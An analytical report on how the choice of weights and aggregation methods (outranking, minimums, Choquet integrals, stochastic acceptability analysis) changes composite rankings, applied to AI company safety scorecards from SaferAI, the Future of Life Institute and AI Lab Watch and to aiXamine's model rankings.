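Outranking prevents a huge lead on one part from offsetting a failure on another, but several narrow leads can still outweigh the failure. P beats Q on two of three parts, so with equal weights it wins by 67% to 33%, and it would still win if it never refused a weapons request. ELECTRE, a family of outranking methods, addresses this with vetoes. If the builder sets the veto at 40 points, P can't outrank Q, because it trails by 50 on weapons refusal.

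### What strict rules cost

The minimum ignores everything except the lowest score. A model with scores of 100, 100 and 60 ties with Q, although it dominates Q, and loses to a model with 61 on all three. Fourati rejects the pure minimum because a model's total changes only when its weakest ability does. On AI Lab Watch, no company scored above 8% for preventing scheming in July 2025, so no company's minimum could have been higher than 8%. A company that greatly improved its security would probably not have raised its minimum.

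Strict rules also magnify measurement error. Suppose a company deserves 60 in each of six domains, but each grade has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The average of the six grades would usually be within about 4 points of 60. The lowest grade would average about 47, because taking the lowest grade selects for downward errors. With twelve domains it would average about 44, so a company can look worse just because the publisher graded it in more domains.

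At low scores, the geometric mean can be even more sensitive to grading errors than the minimum. If a grader gives P one point too many on weapons refusal, the arithmetic mean rises by 0.3, the minimum by 1 and the geometric mean by 1.4. Uncertainty is also harder to calculate for a minimum. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) notes that a standard method for estimating it fails when two parts tie for the lowest score.

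Pass marks have a similar weakness near the threshold. If the pass mark is 50, models with true scores of 49 and 51 are almost equally safe, but one fails and the other passes, and a small measurement error could reverse the two results. The builder also has to justify the threshold, since choosing it is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight.

Some composite scores combine strict rules with averages. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, offers a worst-case score that takes a model's lowest result on each test item across several conditions, then averages these minimums. Good behavior under one condition therefore can't offset bad behavior under another on the same item, but passing some items can still offset failing others.

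The Choquet integral, which Corrente and colleagues used for their innovation index, lets a builder limit compensation between particular parts. In its simpler form, it adds a term to the weighted sum for each chosen pair of parts, and that term can count only the lower of the two scores. Suppose transparency, honesty and weapons refusal get 20% each, and the two pairs that include weapons refusal also get 20% each. P then scores 42 and Q scores 60. A model with 10 for transparency and 90 for the other two scores 58, so failing on transparency lowers the total much less than failing on weapons refusal, as P does. However, the builder has to choose more numbers, because any pair of parts may need its own weight.

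## The case for publishing ranges and profiles instead of one ranking

Equal weights, experts' weights, statistical weights and strict rules each produce a single ranking, and each method has informed defenders. If the methods put two companies in different orders, a publisher who reports that one is third and the other fourth claims to know more than anyone does. The publisher could instead report which comparisons hold under many different weights and which depend on the weights it chose.

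Economists who publish a statistical estimate usually include figures showing how reliable it is. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) points out that publishers of composite scores do nothing similar for their ranks. *Stochastic Multiattribute Acceptability Analysis* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2015) objects that fixed weights assume an average person, although people differ in what they care about. It therefore considers every possible set of weights when ranking Italian regions.

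### Reporting only dominance

The most cautious publisher would place one company above another only if it dominates the other. Foster and colleagues call such a comparison fully robust and prove that it requires dominance. If a company trails its rival on even one part, putting all the weight on that part reverses their order. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of companies are unranked.

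Partial orders work well with letter grades because they depend only on which company got the higher grade on each part. A publisher could count an A as 4 points or 40 without changing which companies dominate others.

Foster and colleagues tried this on the older Human Development Index, a plain average of health, education and living standards, using 2004 data for 177 countries. One country dominated the other in 69.7% of pairs. If the three scores were unrelated, that would happen in only about 25% of pairs, so the high figure mostly reflects how often countries that do well on one part also do well on the others. Among the top ten countries, however, one dominated the other in only 4 of the 45 pairs. Norway ranked first, but of the other nine it dominated only the Netherlands, which ranked tenth. A reader could trust every comparison in such a partial order but would learn almost nothing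 about how the top countries compare, which is where most of the attention goes.

Adding parts makes dominance rarer. If the parts were unrelated, dominance would occur in about 3% of pairs with six parts and in practically none with 65 indicators. Partial orders also ignore the size of a lead. A company that leads by 50 points in five domains and trails by one point in the sixth does not dominate its rival, so a partial order would not rank either above the other.

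### Mixing in other weights

Between one set of weights and all possible sets, there is a lot of room. Foster and colleagues fill it by mixing the publisher's weights, w⁰, with any other set, v:

w = (1 − ε)w⁰ + εv

The number ε (epsilon) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the publisher doubts the original weights. With equal weights on three parts and an ε of 0.25, each part can have anywhere from 25% to 50% of the weight. If an order holds for every set of weights in that range, it is epsilon-robust at that level. Since the totals are weighted sums, the publisher only needs to check the extreme sets of weights, 50/25/25, 25/50/25 and 25/25/50.

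The publisher can also calculate the largest ε that an order survives. Let M be the leader's margin under the original weights, and let L be the rival's largest lead on any single part. In the worst case, all of the added weight goes to that part, and the leader's margin becomes (1 − ε)M − εL. This reaches zero when ε equals

r = M / (M + L)

If the rival leads on no part, r is 100%. The table shows three comparisons from the Human Development Index. The r values were calculated from more precise data than the rounded margins.

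| Comparison | Margin with equal weights (M) | Rival's largest lead on one part (L) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | None | 100% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 | 27.9% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 | 14.3% |

The size of a country's lead is a poor guide to whether it would survive a change in weights. Australia leads Sweden by the same margin as Ireland leads Canada, but no weights can put Sweden ahead of Australia, while Canada overtakes Ireland once health gets about 43% of the weight. The number of places between two countries is an equally poor guide. Norway's lead over fourth-placed Ireland has an r of 85.7%, but its lead over seventh-placed Japan has an r of only 27.6%. Across all 177 countries, r was at least 25% in about 92% of pairs, but among the top ten it was that high in only 20 of 45 pairs.

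This measure shows how secure each comparison is, which a partial order does not. But describing ten countries takes 45 numbers, and r depends on which other weights the publisher allows. Foster and colleagues let publishers restrict those weights. If everyone agrees that health should count for a third and only the other two weights are in dispute, Ireland leads Canada under every permitted set, and r rises from 14% to 100%. A publisher may have good reasons for such a limit, but narrow limits also make any ranking look more secure, so the limits need as much justification as the weights.

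The method works for geometric means too, since the logarithm of a geometric mean is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores.

### Sampling the weights

In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) calculated which weights would make each option the winner, whereas the usual procedure is to choose weights and then calculate a winner. Their method is now known as stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis.

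Suppose model A scores 80 and 40 on two safety tests, and model B scores 50 and 60. A leads by 30 points on the first test and trails by 20 on the second, so the models tie when the first test's weight is 20 / 50, or 0.4. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A ranks first for 60% of the weights and B for the other 40%.

With more tests and models, a computer draws thousands of sets of weights, ranks the models under each, and counts the results. The rank acceptability of model i for rank k is

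b(i, k) = draws in which model i takes rank k / all draws

With 10,000 draws, random error usually changes these shares by less than one percentage point.

The weights in each draw must add up to 1, so analysts often take them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers with that sum. Its simplest version is like cutting a stick at random points and using the lengths of the pieces as weights. Two cuts give weights for three parts of the score, and every possible set is equally likely. The distribution has a parameter, α, for each part of the score, and setting every α to 1 gives the stick-cutting version. Raising them all equally pulls the draws toward equal weights. In the example of A and B, raising both α values from 1 to 10 increases A's share of wins from 60% to 81%.

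The original method counted only first places. Lahdelma and Salminen extended it to all ranks in *SMAA-2* (2001), because first places can favor extreme options and miss a good compromise. Suppose a third model, C, scores 65 and 55. With evenly spread weights, the three models have these rank acceptabilities:

| Model | Scores | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 40 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
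| B | 50, 60 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| C | 65, 55 | 25% | 75% | 0% |

B and C come first equally often, but B comes last under most weights and C never does. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid a bad choice has a good reason to pick C, although A comes first twice as often as C.

*New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) describes two more results that a publisher can report. A model's central weights are the average of all the weights that put it first: 75/25 for A, 12.5/87.5 for B and 37.5/62.5 for C. Readers can look for the set closest to their own priorities. A model's confidence factor is the probability that it would still come first at its central weights, given the uncertainty in the scores. At their respective central weights, A leads by 7.5 points and C by only 2.5, so an error in the scores is more likely to move C out of first place.

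Tervonen and colleagues also used the method to compare ten elevator systems for a high-rise building. They narrowed the choice to four, one of which was clearly the best compromise. A shortlist like this may be more useful to someone choosing an AI model than an exact ranking of every candidate.

Readers could easily mistake A's 60% against B for a 60% chance that A is safer, though it is only the share of weightings that put A ahead. Spreading the weightings evenly is not neutral either. If a score has six domains and every α is 1, about 27% of the draws give at least one domain less than 1% of the weight, which few people would defend. Tervonen notes that analysts can exclude such draws by setting a minimum and maximum for each weight.

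Tervonen also warns that the scale affects the results. If a publisher compared only A and B and put their scores on a min-max scale, A's scores would become 1 and 0, and B's would become 0 and 1. A's share of wins would fall from 60% to 50%, although neither the models nor the method of drawing weights had changed.

### An early test on national AI rankings

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise ranked 62 countries by AI capacity. Tortoise weighted seven domains, from 26% for research and 24% for commercial ventures down to 4% for government strategy. Moving one percentage point of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea, ranked fifth and sixth, swap places.

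Campello and colleagues drew each weight at random between 0 and 1, then ranked one country above another if it had the higher total in more than half of the draws. The United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh and Germany rose from eighth to fifth. About 30% of country pairs changed order (a Kendall's tau of 0.4).

A second test kept Tortoise's order of priorities and randomized only the sizes of the weights. The United Kingdom stayed fourth, so its position seems to depend on research and commercial ventures counting most. But 26% of pairs still changed order, so agreeing on which domains matter more was not enough to settle the ranking.

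Campello and colleagues built their new rankings from their simulations. They consider these rankings more robust because they are closer, on average, to the simulated rankings, but that is expected given how they were built. Each new ranking is also still a single order, and when weights are drawn evenly, the country that wins most draws is usually the one that would win with equal weights. The rank acceptabilities are more informative because they show that most countries had only a low probability of holding the place Tortoise gave them.

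The choice of weights can change which model ranks first, even when a few models lead under most weightings. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 sets of weights for a safety ranking. Four models together took 82% of the first places, but eight models came first at least once.

### Letting readers set the weights

A publisher can also leave the choice of weights to the reader. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, by Fattorini and colleagues, has a slider from 0 to 10 for every domain and indicator. The tool divides each setting by the sum of the settings, so only their ratios matter. If all eight domains are at 5 and a reader moves one to 10, its share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to 22%. Each default setting is the median of the weights that four senior team members chose separately. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025)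 kept the customizable features and extended the data through 2024.

Adjustable weights let readers with clear priorities get a ranking that reflects those priorities. But they see only one ranking at a time, and have to keep moving the sliders to find out whether slightly different weights would change it. Readers without firm views will probably keep the defaults, so the publisher's weights still determine what most people see.

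Some results would hold under most readers' weights. In the 2023 ranking, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. Domain scores run from 0 to 100, so China could not lead by more than 100 points in any domain. Even with a lead that large, r would be about 30 / (30 + 100), or 23%. A tool could display r next to the sliders so that readers can see where adjusting the weights is likely to change the ranking.

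### The case for a single number

Single numbers attract attention. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that published rankings generate interest and can affect how institutions allocate resources, and Campello and colleagues think that global rankings influence national AI strategies. Neither paper measures the effect, and AI companies may respond differently from governments. Still, a company ranked seventh of nine would plausibly feel pressure to improve. If the publisher says only that the company ranks between fourth and eighth, depending on the weights, the company can more easily dismiss the result as opinion.

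However, pressure from an exact rank may not make anyone safer. If 0.01 points separate two companies, the lower one can overtake its rival by rewording a policy. It may also dismiss the whole ranking as arbitrary, including the parts that would hold under any reasonable weights.

People who read and build scorecards disagree about how prominent the numbers should be. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, questioned AI Lab Watch's many numbers on the online forum LessWrong in May 2025. Stein-Perlman defended them and knew of no great way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Anders Lindström, who had asked what the percentages meant, liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly to base a score on guesswork.

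A user named habryka, who had helped design the site, argued that numbers let readers quickly find the categories in which companies differ most or score especially high or low, without having to read through a huge amount of prose.

This is a good argument for a profile, meaning a separate score for each company in each category, but a weaker one for a total. Readers of a profile can spot a very low score for preventing scheming without knowing how much that category counts. A profile also keeps a serious failure visible when the company does well elsewhere. However, readers have to weigh the categories themselves, and many will probably just count the high and low scores, which amounts to using roughly equal weights without noticing.

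A publisher can report a headline number and show how uncertain it is. Foster and colleagues propose reporting r alongside the totals and ranks. The publisher could turn these figures into a range of ranks for each company or country, so that readers don't have to study every pair. In the Human Development Index, for example, suppose that health, education and living standards must each have at least a quarter of the weight. Among the top ten countries, Norway would then always rank first or second. Ireland, officially fourth, could rank no higher than second and no lower than eighth, and the United States, officially eighth, could rank no higher than fourth. Journalists could still report that Norway was at or near the top, but they would have much less reason to write about Ireland beating Canada.

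## Do lab rankings change under other reasonable weights?

Three scorecards rank AI companies on safety: SaferAI's, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. On each, the leading companies stay ahead of most others under almost any weights. Many of the middle and lower places are close to ties, as is first place on SaferAI's scorecard.

The break-even weights below were calculated for this report from the published scores. When one part's weight changes, the calculation keeps the other parts' weights in the same proportions to one another. Some results are ranges because the publishers round their scores.

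### SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues give each domain a quarter of the total.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
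| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

On these figures, one company dominates the other in 33 of the 66 pairs. Anthropic and OpenAI each dominate nine companies, which accounts for 18 of those pairs. Neither dominates the other. Anthropic also doesn't dominate Meta, which beats it on risk analysis, and OpenAI doesn't dominate G42, which beats it on governance. Meta would pass Anthropic only if risk analysis had more than 76% of the weight, and G42 would pass OpenAI only if governance had more than 81%. Few people would defend such weights, so Anthropic and OpenAI stay in the top two places under reasonable weights.

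The order of the two companies is much less certain. OpenAI leads when governance is weighted below 19%, but this threshold is imprecise because the domain scores are rounded to whole percentages. The true gap in each domain could be up to a point larger or smaller than the published one. The threshold could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 25%, and at 25%, the weight SaferAI uses, the two companies would be tied. Stelling and colleagues publish the score for every indicator, so readers could narrow this range.

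One could also grade companies against the industry's best current practice. Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" for each domain, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any rival on every indicator. The ceilings are 47% for risk identification, 28% for analysis, 54% for treatment and 75% for governance. Dividing each domain score by its ceiling before averaging gives OpenAI 71% and Anthropic 68%. Meta also moves up to third with 51%, ahead of G42 with 49% and Google DeepMind with 47%. Giving risk analysis 40% of the weight and governance 15% produces the same order.

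The reason for these weights doesn't depend on which lab ranks first, which counts in their favor. But under them, OpenAI gets full marks for risk analysis with a score of 28%. A low top score may mean that good methods don't exist yet, in which case it seems fair to expect less. It may also mean that every company has neglected the problem, in which case the weights lower the standard where the industry is failing.

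Lower in the ranking, Google DeepMind passes Meta once risk treatment has more than about 34% of the weight, though rounding in the scores means the threshold could be anywhere from 25% to 44%. A weight of 40% is easy to defend, because risk treatment covers the safeguards, while the other domains cover how a company finds, measures and supervises risks. With 40% for treatment and 20% for each of the others, Google DeepMind leads Meta by 21.6% to 21.0%. Someone could argue for keeping Meta ahead because safeguards are of little use if a company has misjudged the risks.

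G42 ranks third because of its governance score. Meta would pass it if governance had less than about 14% of the weight, and Google DeepMind would also pass it below 12%. Microsoft and Amazon have the same total, so any change in the weights separates them. More weight on treatment or governance puts Microsoft ahead, and more weight on identification or analysis puts Amazon ahead.

Some of these grades are also based on outdated documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released a new one in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. It also urges Anthropic to reverse the new version's retreat from its commitment to pause. A loss of 31 points on the indicator for halting development would erase Anthropic's small lead over OpenAI, even with the weights unchanged.

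### The AI Safety Index and the scores behind its letters

The AI Safety Index is harder to recalculate because the Future of Life Institute publishes a number for each company's total but only letters for the domains. These are the grades from July 2026:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
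| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

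The institute rounds scores down when it converts them to letters. Anthropic's total of 2.66 earns a C+, which starts at 2.3, although it is closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-. The domain letters appear to be rounded down too, because their average is below the published total for every company. A C+ can therefore mean any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

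The totals make it possible to work around this. Multiplying a company's total by six gives the sum of its domain scores. Subtracting either the lowest or the highest score that one domain's letter allows, then dividing by five, gives the upper or lower limit of the company's average without that domain. If two companies' ranges don't overlap, their order is certain.

Anthropic, OpenAI and third-placed Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade in all six domains than any of the other six companies, so no positive domain weights could bring another company into the top three.

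The order of the top three is fairly secure. According to the institute, Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI leads. Both have a C+ in risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead there is less than 0.4 points, and OpenAI could pass Anthropic overall only if that domain had more than about 57% of the weight. Google DeepMind could pass OpenAI only if current harms and information sharing, where the two have the same letter grades, together had more than half of the weight.

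OpenAI might also take first place under one less extreme weighting. A reader who cares only about catastrophic risk could count risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, and drop the other three domains. Anthropic would still lead on letter grades, but only because it has a B- for safety frameworks and OpenAI has a C+. The scores behind those two grades could be almost identical, at 2.70 and 2.69, while OpenAI's lead in risk assessment could be nearly 0.4, so the published figures aren't enough to determine who would come first.

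Less drastic changes to the weights affect only the lower half of the ranking. The next table shows which companies might change places if one domain were left out.

| Domain left out | Companies that might change places |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud |
| Current harms | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI; also DeepSeek and Mistral |
| Safety frameworks | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud; also xAI and DeepSeek |
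| Existential safety | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud |
| Governance | None |
| Information sharing | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud |

Doubling the weight of any one domain changes even less, since only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. Meta stays fourth as long as current harms, its weakest domain apart from existential safety, has less than 37% of the weight. At 50%, Meta would certainly fall behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because it got a D- for current harms and they each got a C-.

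Leaving out current harms, where xAI has an F, could move xAI ahead of Z.ai. Averaging the remaining letter grades puts xAI ahead, 0.54 to 0.34, but the published totals leave the order uncertain. They imply that without current harms, xAI's average is between 0.64 and 0.78 and Z.ai's is between 0.66 and 0.72. xAI would move ahead if its F stood for a score below about 0.3, and would stay behind if it stood for one above about 0.6.

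A little extra weight on governance might erase Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud. If Alibaba Cloud's true lead in governance is 0.3 points, raising that domain's weight from 17% to 19% would be enough. A single reviewer's grade could also have changed the order. If one of seven reviewers had given Alibaba Cloud a D- instead of an F in one domain, its total would have risen by 0.017, enough to pass Z.ai. The effect may have been larger, because not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can check how much the reviewers disagreed.

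### Five companies within 0.19 points

The lower places were much less secure in the previous edition. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked eight companies. Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, while the other five scored between 0.98 and 1.17. Doubling the weight of one domain was enough to change the order of those five.

| Company | Current harms | Information sharing | Published total | Total with current harms doubled | Total with information sharing doubled |
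|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | F | C | 1.17 | 1.00 to 1.10 | 1.29 to 1.33 |
| Z.ai | D | C- | 1.12 | 1.10 to 1.15 | 1.20 to 1.25 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | 1.10 | 1.13 to 1.19 | 1.04 to 1.09 |
| DeepSeek | D+ | C- | 1.02 | 1.06 to 1.12 | 1.12 to 1.16 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D+ | 0.98 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 1.03 to 1.08 |

If current harms counted double, Meta would have ranked above xAI whatever the exact domain scores were. xAI's six scores add up to 7.02, and counting its F in current harms again would add at most 0.7, for an average of at most 1.10 over seven. Meta's add up to 6.60, and counting its D+ again would add at least 1.3, for an average of at least 1.13. Meta would have come fourth or fifth. If information sharing counted double instead, DeepSeek would have passed Meta, which would have come seventh or eighth.

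Both changes are defensible. The institute describes current harms as the domain for demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes, and a reader may well think outcomes should count for more. Information sharing could count for more because outsiders depend on it to check everything else. Meta ranked first or nearly first among the companies outside the top three under one reasonable set of priorities, and at or near the bottom of the list under another.

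News coverage of the index barely reflected this. In the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst possible grades. Alibaba Cloud had the lowest total, and all five had an F for existential safety.

It is also easy to read too much into changes in rank between editions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall is substantial, because its total dropped by 0.52 points. Meta gained 0.22 points, but it had started only 0.07 points behind fourth place. Its new lead of 0.44 points over fifth place matters more than its rise, because its rank no longer depends on small differences in weight.

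The panel also changed, as two of the eight reviewers from December did not take part in July and one joined. This made the weights within the domains somewhat different. The change in panel probably made less difference than the companies' own conduct, but it is impossible to tell because the grades are confidential.

### AI Lab Watch's seven categories

AI Lab Watch publishes numbers for every category, which makes its ranking easy to recalculate. These are the scores from July 2025:

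| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
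| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Total | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic dominates OpenAI here, although the two nearly tie in SaferAI's grades. Google DeepMind beats Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, which all concern preparation for more capable AI. Google DeepMind would rank first only if those three had about 73% of the weight, up from 39% now.

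Google DeepMind's hold on second place is less secure. It leads OpenAI by 3.6 points, and 2.7 of those come from safety research. People can reasonably disagree about whether a scorecard should give credit for research, because a company can publish excellent papers and still release a model without using what it learned. If AI Lab Watch dropped the category and kept the other weights in proportion, Google DeepMind would still lead OpenAI, but only by about one point. If it dropped planning too, OpenAI would probably move ahead, by 15.3% to 14.5%, although rounding could account for that gap.

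Someone who doubts that research deserves credit might also doubt that planning does, since a published plan is a document rather than a safeguard. The same objection applies to sharing risk information, which also consists largely of documents and is OpenAI's strongest advantage over Google DeepMind. Removing all three categories would put Google DeepMind back in front, by 14.7% to 13.4%.

Another test is to borrow weights from a different scorecard, since nobody chose those to favor a company on AI Lab Watch. The AI Safety Index gives information sharing a sixth of the total, about twice its share on AI Lab Watch. With that weight, Google DeepMind would still lead OpenAI by 1.5 points. To catch up, OpenAI would need information sharing to count for about 23% of the total.

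Meta ranks above xAI exactly when safety research has more weight than sharing risk information, and the two tie when the weights are equal. Meta scores 28% for research and 0% for information sharing, xAI scores the reverse, and their other scores are the same. xAI and Microsoft are even closer, with unrounded totals of 2.93% and 2.85%.

No sensible weighting would lift any of the bottom four companies into the top three. xAI has the best chance because it scores higher than Google DeepMind on information sharing, but that category would need more than 58% of the weight for xAI to overtake Google DeepMind.

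All three scorecards put Anthropic first and OpenAI well above Meta. Their agreement is some evidence for this order, but the scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of publications for part of its existential safety domain. However, its own reviewers assign the grades, so they could disagree with the other two scorecards.

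### What critics of the rankings object to

Critics of the AI Safety Index have objected to its indicators, its reviewers and how people use it. Revising the index to address these objections would change the ranking in some cases and have little effect in others.

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalizes open-source efforts. Its models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and Mistral argues that this lets businesses build in the safety controls they need. It also sees a risk in a few companies privately deciding what is safe for everyone else.

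The complaint has some basis. One indicator asks whether a company prevents people from disabling a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder when people have their own copy of the model. In December the Future of Life Institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing model weights. But changing the domain weights would not help Mistral much, because its best domain grade is a D- and no weighting of the six domains could give it a higher overall grade. Mistral also has not published a full safety framework or returned the institute's survey, though it could have done both while keeping its models open.

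Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. Leaving out existential safety, the domain where these views would be most likely to distort the ranking, would not change the order of any companies except perhaps Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The reviewers' views could still affect how they weigh indicators in the other domains. They may also have lowered everyone's grades, which would matter to a reader who asks whether any company is safe enough, but would not favor one company over another.

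The information sharing domain is open to a similar objection. One of its ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Endorsing that call expresses a policy position rather than disclosing information. If a reader who distrusts these indicators drops the whole domain, again only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might change places.

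In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) raises a different objection, that ranking Anthropic first contradicts the reviewers' criticism of its "questionable military engagements". These include a reported link to a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted not knowing how the military used the company's system.

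Military use is one of nine indicators in current harms. If reviewers weighted those nine equally, it would make up less than 2% of the total, and dropping from an A to an F on it would lower a company's score by 0.07 points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, so it would stay first even with an F on this indicator. Anyone who thinks military use should count for much more can't recalculate the ranking, because the institute publishes no grades for individual indicators.

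A pass mark would change the ranking much more than a higher weight would. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military uses, while xAI and Mistral actively seek defense partnerships. A rule that failed every company doing or seeking military work would remove all six and leave Z.ai in first place with a D-. Z.ai's place would also be disputed, because the United States alleges that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny.

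eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) raises a more practical point for people choosing an AI product. It considers the index more useful for judging how companies govern themselves than for ranking products, because the scores are not certifications of how safely individual models perform. A buyer could reasonably give half of the weight to current harms, the domain with the results of safety tests on models, and a tenth to each of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep the top three places in the same order, but Meta would fall from fourth to sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

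## Do model rankings change under other reasonable weights?

Someone choosing an AI product needs a ranking of models rather than companies, and which model comes first can depend heavily on the weights. On aiXamine, which covers more than 120 models, six sets of weights meant for different users produce four different top models. But two smaller rankings kept the same leader under nearly every weighting tested.

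### Six kinds of user and four winners

Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 language models for aiXamine. They sorted the tests into nine areas, scored each area from 0 to 100 and averaged the nine scores equally. The table shows the four models that come first under at least one of their weightings. Three are the smaller, cheaper versions in their model families, but the published ranking calls them simply GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5.

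| Area | What earns a high score | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Right answers despite misleading wording | 71.6 | 77.2 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Code security | Code without exploitable flaws | 79.7 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Fairness and bias | Even treatment of social groups | 68.8 | 76.7 | 62.7 | 67.5 |
| Hallucination | Accurate answers that stick to the source | 83.9 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
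| Jailbreak robustness | Keeping to safety rules under attack | 90.2 | 70.3 | 98.5 | 51.4 |
| Privacy | Protecting personal data | 69.4 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 91.1 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Right answers when the style of a text changes | 89.5 | 91.6 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Over-refusal | Answering harmless requests | 87.9 | 94.4 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| Safety alignment | Handling harmful requests safely | 95.6 | 93.2 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
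| Average | | 81.8 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 78.0 |

With equal weights, GPT-5 mini ranks first, Gemini 3 Flash second, Claude Haiku 4.5 fourth and GPT-4o seventh. Deniz and colleagues created five other sets of weights, each for a different use of a model, and applied them to the fifteen models with the highest equal-weight averages.

| Profile | Areas with extra weight | First place | Second place | Lead |
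|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.2 |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety alignment | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | 0.4 |
| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial and jailbreak robustness | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, unfamiliar inputs | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | 1.4 |
| Content moderator | Safety alignment, jailbreak robustness, over-refusal | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 |
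| Research | Privacy, fairness, hallucination | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.1 |

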